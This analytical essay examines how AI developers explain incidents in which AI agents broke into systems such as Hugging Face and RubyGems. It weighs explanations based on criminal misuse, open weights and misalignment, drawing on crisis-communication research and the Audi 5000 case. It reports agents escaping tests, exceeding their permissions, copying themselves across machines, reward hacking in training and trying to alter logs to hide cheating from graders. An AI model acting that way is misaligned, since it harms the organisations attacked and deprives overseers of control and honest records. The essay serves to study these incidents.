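Forlini concludes that everyone opposing a ban had a business interest in preventing it, though she allows that some of the concern was probably genuine. Nearly everyone in this debate has a financial interest in the outcome, so that alone isn't enough to discredit an argument.

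### What a simple capture story leaves out

OpenAI released open-weight models of its own in August 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) reports that Altman had already admitted OpenAI might have been on the "wrong side of history" by staying closed. Around the release, OpenAI called the choice between open and closed AI a false one and said the country needed both.

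A defender of the capture theory could reply, with some justification, that OpenAI gives away only models that don't threaten its main business. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that most open-weight models compete on things like cost and control instead of at the frontier. A company that believes this can safely praise open models in general while worrying about the few that catch up. According to Scientific American, Ball warned more bluntly in a post about Kimi K3 that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape".

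But in the same September post, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory rules that would apply only to the "handful" of companies developing the most capable systems. He wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Among other duties, companies would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour. They would also have to notify any organisation if, during development or testing, their models got past its security and reached its confidential information or protected systems. That describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but perhaps not what they did to the German wiki, where they mostly edited pages.

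OpenAI also stood to gain from this request, which it made four days after admitting that its agents had misused wikis, when it needed to look responsible. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the stricter rules OpenAI had earlier called for in California might hinder its competitors and show regulators and investors that it cared about safety. But among those competitors, Lehane's proposal would most affect other frontier developers, including Anthropic and Google, and would spare most companies that release open-weight models.

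The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* is also hard to reconcile with the capture explanation. Published on 28 July, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Willison reports that its 1,324 signatories worked at frontier AI companies and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They signed as individuals, so they didn't commit their companies to anything. Slowing the frontier would hold back the leading developers first, though it could also preserve their lead if the same limits kept others from catching up.

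Warnings about AI can also backfire on the company that makes them. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over security concerns. It lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics blamed Anthropic's own warnings for the restrictions. A Financial Times analysis found that five in every 1,000 words the company published that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times OpenAI's rate. Nobody has shown that the warnings caused the restrictions, but if Anthropic was trying to direct the government's attention towards its competitors, the attempt failed and the government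 restricted Anthropic's own models.

Several large developers have also released both closed and open-weight models. Meta offers closed models such as Muse Spark but became known in AI for its open-weight Llama family. Google sells access to Gemini and gives away the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Both companies signed the letter. If either blamed an outbreak on open-weight releases in general, it would invite questions about its own.

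Anthropic has the strongest incentive to blame open weights because it does not release Claude's weights. Closed-model developers that also release open-weight models would benefit more from blaming a narrower target, such as whoever removed a model's safeguards or the country the model came from.

### If the agents had been Chinese

Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that if the agents had been running on a Chinese company's model, "this would be an international crisis."

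In his hypothetical, the agents could take the same roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, for the same reason, after escaping from the same kind of test. But many people in Washington would probably first consider espionage, a form of misuse, and some would suspect the Chinese government. They would be more likely to demand sanctions than better monitoring of AI tests. The sanctions would hurt Chinese companies and their American customers and benefit US developers.

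Schneier's guess is plausible because officials considered such measures that summer even though no Chinese model had carried out a break-in. The administration discussed sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open-weight models, then backed off after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

Some of the difference in treatment would be reasonable. Congress can summon OpenAI's executives, and US courts can demand its records. They would have far more trouble getting testimony or records from a company in Beijing, so they would have less reason to accept its word that nobody had ordered the attack. But if the model had attacked because its training rewarded cheating, sanctions would not fix that problem, and American developers with similar training would still have to fix theirs.

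Sanctions could also have made the real intrusion harder to investigate. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the work. The company then used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Brookings uses this episode to argue for open-weight models, although a commercial model that made exceptions for verified victims would also have solved the problem.

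OpenAI said in July that its models had become "hyperfocused" on passing a test. If a Chinese company had given the same explanation, hardly anyone in Washington would have believed it, even if the company's records had been identical to OpenAI's.

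## Which explanation does least damage to a developer's reputation?

Blaming a criminal user probably does the least damage to a developer's reputation, as long as people keep believing the explanation. Whether they believe it depends partly on what they already thought of the company, which is why Washington would have reacted so badly if a Chinese developer had said "hyperfocused".

W. Timothy Coombs, who studies how organisations communicate after something goes wrong, covers both effects in his situational crisis communication theory. After an unexpected disaster, people look for somebody to hold responsible. The more responsibility they assign to an organisation, the worse they think of it and the angrier they become, and some of them stop dealing with it. How much they assign depends on the type of crisis:

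- In a victim crisis, something outside the organisation harmed it too, such as a stranger tampering with its products. People assign it little responsibility.
- In an accident, its technology failed without anyone intending harm. People assign it some responsibility.
- In a preventable crisis, its staff made an avoidable mistake or its managers knowingly did wrong. People assign it a great deal of responsibility.

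People judge an organisation more harshly if it has had a similar crisis before or has a record of treating others badly. They then judge an organisation that was the victim of a crisis about as severely as they would normally judge one that had an accident, and they judge one that had an accident as if it could have prevented the crisis.

### How much does blame matter?

Researchers usually test the theory by asking people to read about a crisis and rate the organisation. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies. The more responsible people held an organisation for a crisis, the lower they tended to rate its reputation, with a correlation of −0.54 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Choosing a response that suited the level of blame was associated with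 a better reputation, but the correlation was only 0.23.

Squaring these figures suggests that differences in blame are associated with roughly 29% of the variation in reputation, and well-chosen responses with about 5%. A developer therefore has much more to gain from seeming less responsible than from apologising in the right way. But people who already dislike a company may be quicker to blame it, so the −0.54 may partly reflect that dislike. It also varied with the crisis people read about, and may be different for AI agents.

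*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that consumers reacted less badly to a marketing error caused by an algorithm than to one caused by a person, because they thought the algorithm had less of a mind and so held it less responsible. They were less forgiving if the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning or did interactive work, all of which can be true of an AI agent.

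These results suggest that OpenAI could hurt its reputation by describing agents as acting on their own, although its critics assumed this would make the company look less responsible. A "swarm" sounds more like a group of minds than a faulty program does. Applying the results here is a guess, though, because the study was about marketing. *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), by the same researchers, advises companies to publicise any technology they use to supervise their algorithms. OpenAI could not have followed this advice in July because it wasn't running its monitoring software on the tests.

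### Where each explanation falls

| Explanation | Type of crisis for the developer | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| "A criminal misused our model." | Victim | The developer had ignored complaints about his account |
| "It was somebody else's open-weight model." | None, if people believe it | Investigators trace the agents to the developer |
| "Our contractor set up the test wrongly." | Victim or accident | The developer had approved the arrangement |
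| "Our model did something nobody foresaw." | Accident | The model had behaved similarly in earlier tests |
| "Our staff saw warnings and carried on." | Preventable | The developer had tried to hide the warnings |

A developer that cared only about its reputation would choose the highest explanation in this table that it could defend, or the open-weight one if it could show that the agents weren't its own. But blaming another company's model offers less protection than it seems to, because people who don't distinguish between AI companies may not care whose weights the agents were using. Anthropic warned investors before its November share offering that a serious incident with any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

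The incidents of 2026 made unforeseen model behaviour a weaker excuse, both with the public and in court. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all now have a history of such crises, so if Coombs is right, people will judge their next accident more like a preventable failure. Blaming a criminal user would still help a developer's reputation, but the developer would get less sympathy as a victim.

The theory is worse at predicting whether a developer will blame misalignment or careless containment. It predicts that a developer will prefer to blame the model, because misalignment looks like a technical error and an open internet connection looks like a human one. In July, Anthropic instead put more weight on the faulty test set-up. This may be because Anthropic sells the model, and a reckless model gives every customer reason to worry, whereas a company can quickly close an open connection.

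### When to admit a model fault early

Crisis researchers call it "stealing thunder" when somebody discloses their own failure first. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) report that earlier research found this makes people think better of the wrongdoer than if a third party breaks the news. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about an anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Some learned of the donation from an oversight committee and others from the politician himself.

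Across this and five similar experiments, wrongdoers seemed more trustworthy and credible if they also explained why they were confessing or how they had discovered the problem. Anthropic explained how it made its discovery when it described searching its old test records. But these explanations didn't make wrongdoers seem more expert, and an AI developer needs people to think it is competent as well as honest. The experiments were also about politicians and doctors, so the results may not apply to a company.

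Two studies suggest that organisations don't always benefit from disclosing bad news themselves. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage to companies without a good reputation but made no difference to those with one. In *Weathering the crisis*, Lee (2016) found that the benefit disappeared when people were explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them. A company that describes its confession as proof of its honesty may therefore get less credit for it.

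These studies compare confessing with being exposed, but a developer may also hope that nobody finds out. Suppose a criminal launches agents on a closed model, and the developer's staff discover that the model then ignored him and began copying itself. The developer could mention only the criminal. On an invented scale, leaving out the model's part does 2 points of damage if nobody exposes the omission and 12 if somebody does, while admitting it immediately does 6. Leaving it out does less damage on average only if the chance of exposure is below 40%, since 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.

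After an outbreak, that chance would probably be much higher than 40%. Victims would have traces of the agents on their own machines, investigators would be asking for records, and employees would know what their colleagues had found. Even a developer that cares only about its reputation should therefore admit the fault early. The chance is much lower if all the evidence is on the developer's own computers, so concern for its reputation would give the developer little reason to admit fault in that case.

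A developer can find out what happened first and still respond early. Research on the theory suggests that after an accident, a full apology protects a reputation no better than an excuse with concern for the victims, and can make people suspect something worse. A company could say on the first day that its model may be at fault and explain what it is checking. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures and found that several standard responses can work, so there is probably no single best one.

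The company's lawyers may object to any of this. *How to tell the crisis* describes well-established tensions between lawyers and crisis teams, and says organisations often stay silent or hesitate to disclose because they fear the social and legal consequences. Admitting on the first day that a model ignored its user might protect a developer's reputation but still cause it to lose a lawsuit.

### When danger impresses people

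A theory about blame leaves out the possibility that people will be impressed. In July, sceptics said that OpenAI benefited from making its technology seem frightening. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that OpenAI had always talked about how dangerous its models were, and that investors took this to mean the models were powerful. Like Klonick, he pointed to OpenAI's planned share offering.

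If Thickstun is right, the explanation that best attracts investors differs from the one that best avoids blame. A developer makes its model sound brilliant by saying it escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, but not by admitting that it gave hundreds of agents the same password. Blaming a criminal can also advertise a model, as when Anthropic reported that Claude had done most of the work in an espionage campaign. Blaming someone else's open-weight model is bad advertising because it suggests to customers that a free competitor can do remarkable things.

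Later events give only limited support to the idea that fear helped OpenAI. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June, but that by late September Altman had signalled it would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks. The disclosures may still have impressed some investors, though the August report was a poor way to promote the company.

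Anthropic might gain in a different way, because many people already associate it with safety research. The State of AI argues that the company's willingness to discuss extreme risks has been an easy way to stand out from competitors. Reporting misalignment in its own models could strengthen that image by showing that it looks for problems and publishes what it finds. *Softening the blow* suggests a smaller gain, since companies with good reputations didn't benefit from breaking bad news themselves. Anthropic's reputation is also mixed. The day before its shares began trading, about 80 prominent researchers, executives and academics called the company reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026).

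### Investors, customers and staff

The National also mentions recent polls showing growing public concern about AI. General concern doesn't indicate which explanation people would forgive, and a developer may care more about a few large customers and shareholders than about the public.

Anthropic's share offering is the best available evidence of how investors react when a developer admits fault. On 1 June, before it had discovered any of its four breaches, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus (Anthropic, 2026). It disclosed all four breaches and admitted that its models had behaved recklessly while it was still preparing to sell shares. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that it priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, above its projected range of $70 to $78. The shares closed the next day at just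 over $97, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

Admitting misalignment didn't prevent Anthropic's share offering, the biggest in history. That doesn't mean it helped, because investors had other things to consider. Moran reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. A Morningstar analyst quoted by The National valued the shares at $92 and listed the need for rapid growth, the cost of running models and uncertain competition as risks. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research was more concerned about safety, and told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" raised immediate questions about whether Anthropic could keep growing.

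In its prospectus, Anthropic warned about both "misaligned behavior" and people who use its models for weapons or cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company used the 2025 espionage campaign to illustrate misuse. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents to illustrate the risks of autonomous AI.

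This is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because companies commonly disclose a long list of risks before selling shares, and leaving one out could expose them to lawsuits. Page count is also a poor measure of how seriously a company describes a danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal company.

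Business customers want to know whether the same thing could happen on their network. Amodei has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If so, misalignment may be the worst explanation to give them, and a criminal or a badly configured test would worry them less. The Los Angeles Times reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither is locked into a long-term contract. If their security teams lost confidence in Anthropic's models, that could harm the company more than an unfavourable poll.

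Anthropic's sales show no mass departure of customers. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, when it disclosed the breaches, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considers this growth slow for Anthropic, but thinks the main reason was that competitors' models had improved relative to Anthropic's. Some customers may still have left because of the breaches, but growth elsewhere would hide their departure.

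An incomplete explanation may satisfy staff least, because some of them will have read the records. A reputation for safety also helps a company recruit staff. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and later resigned. The State of AI reports that he considered the safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. He complained about competition rather than how Anthropic explained incidents, and one resignation is weak evidence about a company with about 5,300 employees.

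Selling shares to the public could make a misleading explanation riskier for a developer. Amodei promised on the first day of trading that Anthropic would not bend to "business or political pressure" on safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the company later blamed an outbreak on a criminal while its own records suggested Claude was responsible, it would break that promise to its new shareholders, who could sue if the truth came out and the share price fell.

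## When would misuse or an open-weight release be the correct diagnosis?

If agents kept running for months after a closed-model developer discovered them, the developer would probably be right to say the agents were using an open-weight model. An agent on a closed model has to contact the developer's service every time it decides what to do next, so the developer can stop it by refusing the request. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control permanently, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

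Open weights could therefore account for most lasting outbreaks even if most outbreaks began on closed models. Suppose 100 groups of agents get loose in a year, 80 on closed models and 20 on open-weight ones. Developers find and cut off 95% of the closed-model groups, leaving 4. Police and hosting companies shut down half of the open-weight groups, leaving 10. Ten of the 14 surviving groups run on open weights.

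This depends heavily on how well developers watch their own services. If they find only 80% of the closed-model groups, 16 survive, and most of the surviving agents run on closed models.

### How agents could last on a closed model

An agent with a supply of stolen accounts could move to a new one whenever the developer closed the one it was using. A criminal could provide the accounts, or the agent could find its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The developer could search for the same pattern of requests across accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. But it might hesitate to withdraw the model because that would also cut off every honest customer.

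If somebody steals a closed model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies, just as it cannot recall weights it has published. The thief could be a criminal, a government or an employee, or the model could copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns of both theft and self-copying. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, cite a controlled test in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that it would have to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in the comparison group. The most capable models may need specialised hardware, which would make their stolen weights harder to use than a small open-weight model.

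Agents could also run unnoticed on the developer's own computers, where they need neither a customer's account nor a stolen copy. Blaming open weights for an outbreak of this kind would be plainly wrong. OpenAI's agents posted on their message board for over two months before the company blocked the test. Such an outbreak would probably last only until staff understood what was happening, because they can usually switch the machines off.

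A closed model could also start an outbreak that continues on open weights. In their experiments, Air and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 install copies of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because the two models had no access to their own weights. If escaped agents did the same, every machine the police seized might be running Qwen. The closed model's developer could truthfully say that nobody could recall the agents, even though the first ones had run on its own model.

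### Could an open-weight model have done it?

An open-weight model can be the source of an outbreak only if it can do what the agents did. In May, Epoch AI calculated that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In AISI's July tests of hacking ability, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks as one released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of open-weight models from 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a 16 October figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3's lag in hacking. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since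 July.

These estimates may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April. AISI and its US counterpart found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. Interconnects adds that comparisons like Epoch's run every model with the same simple software. Developers train their models to work with more elaborate tools, so an agent in the real world might do better than its score suggests.

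The lag between closed and open-weight models provides a rough check on a developer's explanation. Suppose a closed model released in January is the first that can keep itself running for months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, the first one that can do the same will appear between May and August. An outbreak in March that needed this ability would suggest a closed model or stolen weights. By September, an open-weight model would be a plausible explanation.

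However, investigators can't rely on tests from the day a model came out, because people may later find ways to make its published weights more dangerous. A commenter on *We have no plan for preventing loss of control* points out that Llama 3 405B could not reason at length before answering when Meta released it in July 2024. By February 2025, anyone could cheaply train it to do so with about a thousand examples.

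An outbreak may not need the best model. Agents that have to pay for their own computing would last longer on a cheap model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. According to Air and colleagues, a small Qwen model can run on a single rented processor for $1 to $2 an hour. That is at most about $1,440 for a 30-day month, which an agent might earn from a few coding jobs.

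### What happens when somebody tells a model to copy itself

Air and colleagues, most of whom work at Palisade Research, told AI agents to break into a computer and set up a working copy of a model there, to test whether they could.

| Model | Weights | Success when the model didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 33% | 27% |
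| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 33% | 15% |

The rates without refusals better indicate what criminals could do with an open-weight model, because they can often train the refusals away. For a closed model, the right-hand column matters more, though users can sometimes get around a refusal by describing the task differently.

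In a further experiment, a Qwen model copied itself across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction. The researchers then stopped it. The target machines were deliberately vulnerable and lacked the defences of a real company, and the agents knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that were powerful enough and that the agents could break into.

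Other evidence on lasting replication is mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, calls it speculative and conflicting. The review compares two 2025 studies that weakly support opposite conclusions about whether models can replicate autonomously. Neither showed agents sustaining themselves without human help while acquiring resources and avoiding detection.

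There is even less reason to think that today's models would start copying themselves spontaneously. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although models' success rate when they did try rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure, so AISI's finding is only partly reassuring.

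Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the more realistic near-term concern was criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Criminal misuse seems a sensible first guess for an outbreak in which agents copy themselves, because a criminal can give agents the same instruction the study's researchers did and can try as often as he likes.

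In the simplest case, misuse and open weights would explain almost everything about the outbreak. Suppose a gang tells an agent running on an open-weight model to copy itself to as many machines as it can and mine cryptocurrency there. The agent does this, and its copies keep running after the police arrest the gang. This is misuse because the agents did what the gang wanted, and the open-weight release matters because nobody can recall the weights. Misalignment researchers would have little to study, except perhaps why the model agreed.

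### Counting the culprits

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of agent incidents that separates those a person directed from those an agent began unprompted. Tribune Online is probably right that human-directed attacks are much more common, but any count would depend on who looks for incidents and who reports them.

Victims of crime often report it, and AI companies employ teams to look for criminal users. But unprompted incidents can go unnoticed until a developer searches its own records, as Anthropic's breaches and many of the cases behind OpenAI's hundred notices did. According to Live Science, an experimental agent escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This incident is known because researchers linked to Alibaba described it in a study.

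Suppose criminals direct 900 agent attacks in a year and agents begin another 100 unprompted. Victims report half of the criminal attacks, while developers discover and publish a tenth of the unprompted ones. The public record then contains 450 criminal attacks and 10 unprompted ones, so unprompted attacks make up about 2% of the record but 10% of all attacks.

The record can also understate misuse. Developers log their tests in detail, so there is plenty of evidence when an agent misbehaves in one. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no logs with any AI company, and his victim may never learn that he used AI.

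Even an accurate count of attacks by cause would be an imperfect guide to what caused an outbreak. Most criminals want money or information and have no reason to create agents they can't stop. If agents that attack without being told to are more likely to keep going, they could cause a larger share of outbreaks than of attacks.

### What a misuse explanation is good for

Treating an outbreak as a crime brings in the police, who have powers that an AI company lacks. They can seize servers, trace payments, and ask courts to make hosting companies keep their records. In the invented case of the invoice fraudster, police might trace the money behind the forty false identities and find machines that no AI developer knew about.

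Treating an incident as a crime also encourages victims to preserve evidence and warn others. Hugging Face treated the July intrusion as a crime, and although no criminal was behind it, the evidence the company collected included traces of OpenAI's systems. Investigators who know how attackers got in can tell other likely targets what to look for and which passwords to change.

An AI developer can immediately stop an attack that runs on its closed model by closing the accounts behind it, as Anthropic did in the 2025 espionage campaign. When agents run on open weights, the developer has no account to close, but hosting companies, banks and email providers may have several they can close.

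Speed matters because retraining a model doesn't stop copies that are already running. In Air and colleagues' experiments, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. At one copy an hour, an agent that found enough suitable machines could make 240 copies in that time, even if the copies made none themselves. A developer that suspects that a criminal is responsible should therefore say so early, as long as it presents this as a suspicion and keeps checking its model.

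### The Audi 5000

Audi's experience in the 1980s shows that a company can be mostly right to blame its users and still have something to fix. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), 107 customers had complained to Audi by early 1982 that their cars suddenly accelerated. Audi told NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, that it could find nothing wrong with the cars and suspected that floor mats were jamming the accelerator. It then carried out the first of five recalls.

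Sales fell sharply after reports of runaway Audi 5000s spread in 1986. Time's *Autos Too Fast for Comfort* put the alleged toll at more than 1,300 accidents, five deaths and 441 injuries. Audi's advertisements blamed drivers for pressing the wrong pedal and cited NHTSA in support. In *Audi Runaway Problem*, Hely (1989) treated the advertisements as a public relations scheme to avoid responsibility for dangerous cars.

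Audi had an obvious motive for blaming drivers, but the regulator's study largely supported that explanation. In *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, Pollard and Sussman (1989) studied ten vehicles from several manufacturers. They found no plausible way for the brakes to fail during an incident and then recover without leaving evidence. They concluded that drivers pressing the wrong pedal most probably explained the vast majority of incidents in which the car had no evident fault.

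They also found that the car could contribute to the driver's mistake. In some Audi 5000s, a fault in the engine's idle-speed control could push the car forward at almost 0.3 g for almost two seconds, enough to take it from rest to about 13 miles an hour over about six metres. The surge was much weaker than the full-power acceleration drivers described, but it could startle a driver into hitting the accelerator. Pollard and Sussman also thought brief surges might directly cause some accidents in confined spaces.

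Pedal design mattered too. All the measured vehicles with high complaint rates had pedals that made mistakes more likely, for instance by being close together or feeling alike. Some cars with similar pedals drew few complaints, so the design couldn't explain everything. Complaint numbers were also unreliable, because people had begun using "sudden acceleration" for stuck throttles and other unrelated problems. People could distort counts of AI incidents in the same way by using "rogue agent" for unrelated problems.

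Pollard and Sussman mostly attributed the accidents to drivers, but the remedies they considered were changes to the car. Manufacturers could move the pedals further apart, raise the brake pedal or install a shift-lock, which makes the driver press the brake before putting the car in motion. Cars with shift-locks later had lower complaint rates than comparable cars without them.

The same could be true after an outbreak. A developer might correctly say that a criminal had lied to its model about having permission to attack a company, and the most useful remedy might still be to make the model require proof. Unlike drivers with a shift-lock, though, a criminal will look for a way round the new check.

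Later evidence supported the explanation that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal. *Pedal Errors in Late-Model Automobiles* (Tomerlin and Vernoy, 1990) reported 26 pedal errors in tests of stationary cars and concluded that such mistakes were more common than people generally assumed. The Wall Street Journal's *Manufacturing the Audi Scare* (1989) described the case against the car as invented. But Machine Design's *Sudden acceleration remember Audi* notes that it is "not exactly true" that the regulator cleared Audi of any design defect.

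The Center for Auto Safety's *NHTSAs 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* (2025) argues that the study's conclusion is wrong and complains that NHTSA has cited it ever since to reject requests for new investigations. According to the National Academies, NHTSA used criteria from the study to sort later complaints so that its investigators could concentrate on those in which drivers had probably not pressed the wrong pedal. This saves time if the criteria are sound, but if they are wrong, investigators are least likely to examine the complaints that could reveal the mistake.

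## How can a misuse or open-weight explanation mislead an investigation?

A misuse or open-weight explanation can mislead investigators even when it is true. They may stop looking once they find the person who launched the agents. They may never examine how the developer trained the model or how the model reasoned, or may do so only after somebody has deleted the records. They may then recommend a remedy that leaves the main fault in place.

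### Stopping at the launcher

Suppose the police catch the invoice fraudster from the invented case, and he admits that he removed the model's safeguards and used it to send fake invoices. Prosecutors now have a confession and a crime that a jury can easily understand. Their job is to establish who broke the law, and they can convict him of fraud without learning why his agent stopped sending invoices and began renting servers. They may never find out, which becomes a problem if everybody else treats the conviction as a full explanation.

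Investigators can guard against being misled by comparing what the person asked for with what the agents did. If he asked for invoices and the agents bought servers, his intentions explain only part of what happened. Investigators should recover his instructions from the server rather than rely on his word, since he would have good reason to claim that the agents disobeyed him.

People can also assume a human attacker before they have found one. On 11 May 2026, hundreds of malicious packages began to appear on RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a member of the RubyGems security team announced "a major malicious attack". RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 packages. The people handling the attack assumed that humans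 were behind it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio*. TecnoAndroid names no source for this, but it would have been a natural assumption.

Researchers were puzzled that the packages were collecting information already public on British local government websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. But a comment in one package described the code as a "malicious crawler" for documents from Southwark, a London borough. In May, anyone reading that comment would have mistaken it for a criminal's description of his own work.

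In September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) traced the attack to OpenAI's agents from the packages alone. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author, and the agents had opened 49 of the same files as the agents on the German wiki. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks". Its staff did not realise this until the outsiders found it, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

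The attack therefore went unexplained for four months. After RubyGems reopened sign-ups, the agents published another 88 packages, the last on 18 June. OpenAI's agents had also begun probing Hugging Face by 13 May, using two hijacked user accounts. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who discovered this, thinks catching it at the time could have prevented the July intrusion. He may be right, but OpenAI's staff let the July tests go ahead after seeing other warning signs, so knowing whose agents they were might not have prevented it.

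### Evidence nobody asks for

Police looking for a criminal would ask an AI company for the suspect's account details, payments and instructions to the model. They would have no obvious reason to ask how the company had trained the model.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, some of the most important evidence was in OpenAI's training records, and investigators could not have found it on Hugging Face's servers. In one practice task, OpenAI had told an agent to publish a post on a mock social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular hour. The site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and received a reward. Like the cheating on other tasks, such behaviour became more common during training.

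Kitts and colleagues faced the same limit with RubyGems. They could show that the agents had tried to steal users' access keys, but they couldn't check what the agents had been thinking because they had no access to the chain of thought. Outsiders identified the company from public traces but couldn't diagnose the fault.

Evidence can also disappear during an ordinary clean-up. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI deleted the messages its agents had been leaving for each other after the outage in early July. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the affected service's storage. If it had wiped everything, it would have had fewer records to show how the message board began.

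The model is also evidence, because investigators can use it to replay the incident. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own breaches after replaying them with the same models, which was possible only because it still had them. After the July intrusion, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. That was a sensible way to treat a dangerous model, and unlike deletion, it leaves replays possible. A developer that blamed the incident entirely on a criminal would have less reason to keep the exact version the criminal used.

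OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs and message logs to hide cheating on a test from the program scoring it. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors relied on. But if an agent succeeded in doing this during an outbreak, investigators who already suspected a criminal would probably think he had tampered with the records to hide his involvement.

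With an open-weight model, the evidence is in more places. The company that released the weights has the training records, while the agents' reasoning is on the machines they were using and might be lost when police switch the machines off. Investigators who conclude that the release itself was the problem may not look for the records or the reasoning. They already know that the weights are public and that nobody can recall them, so they may feel they have little left to learn.

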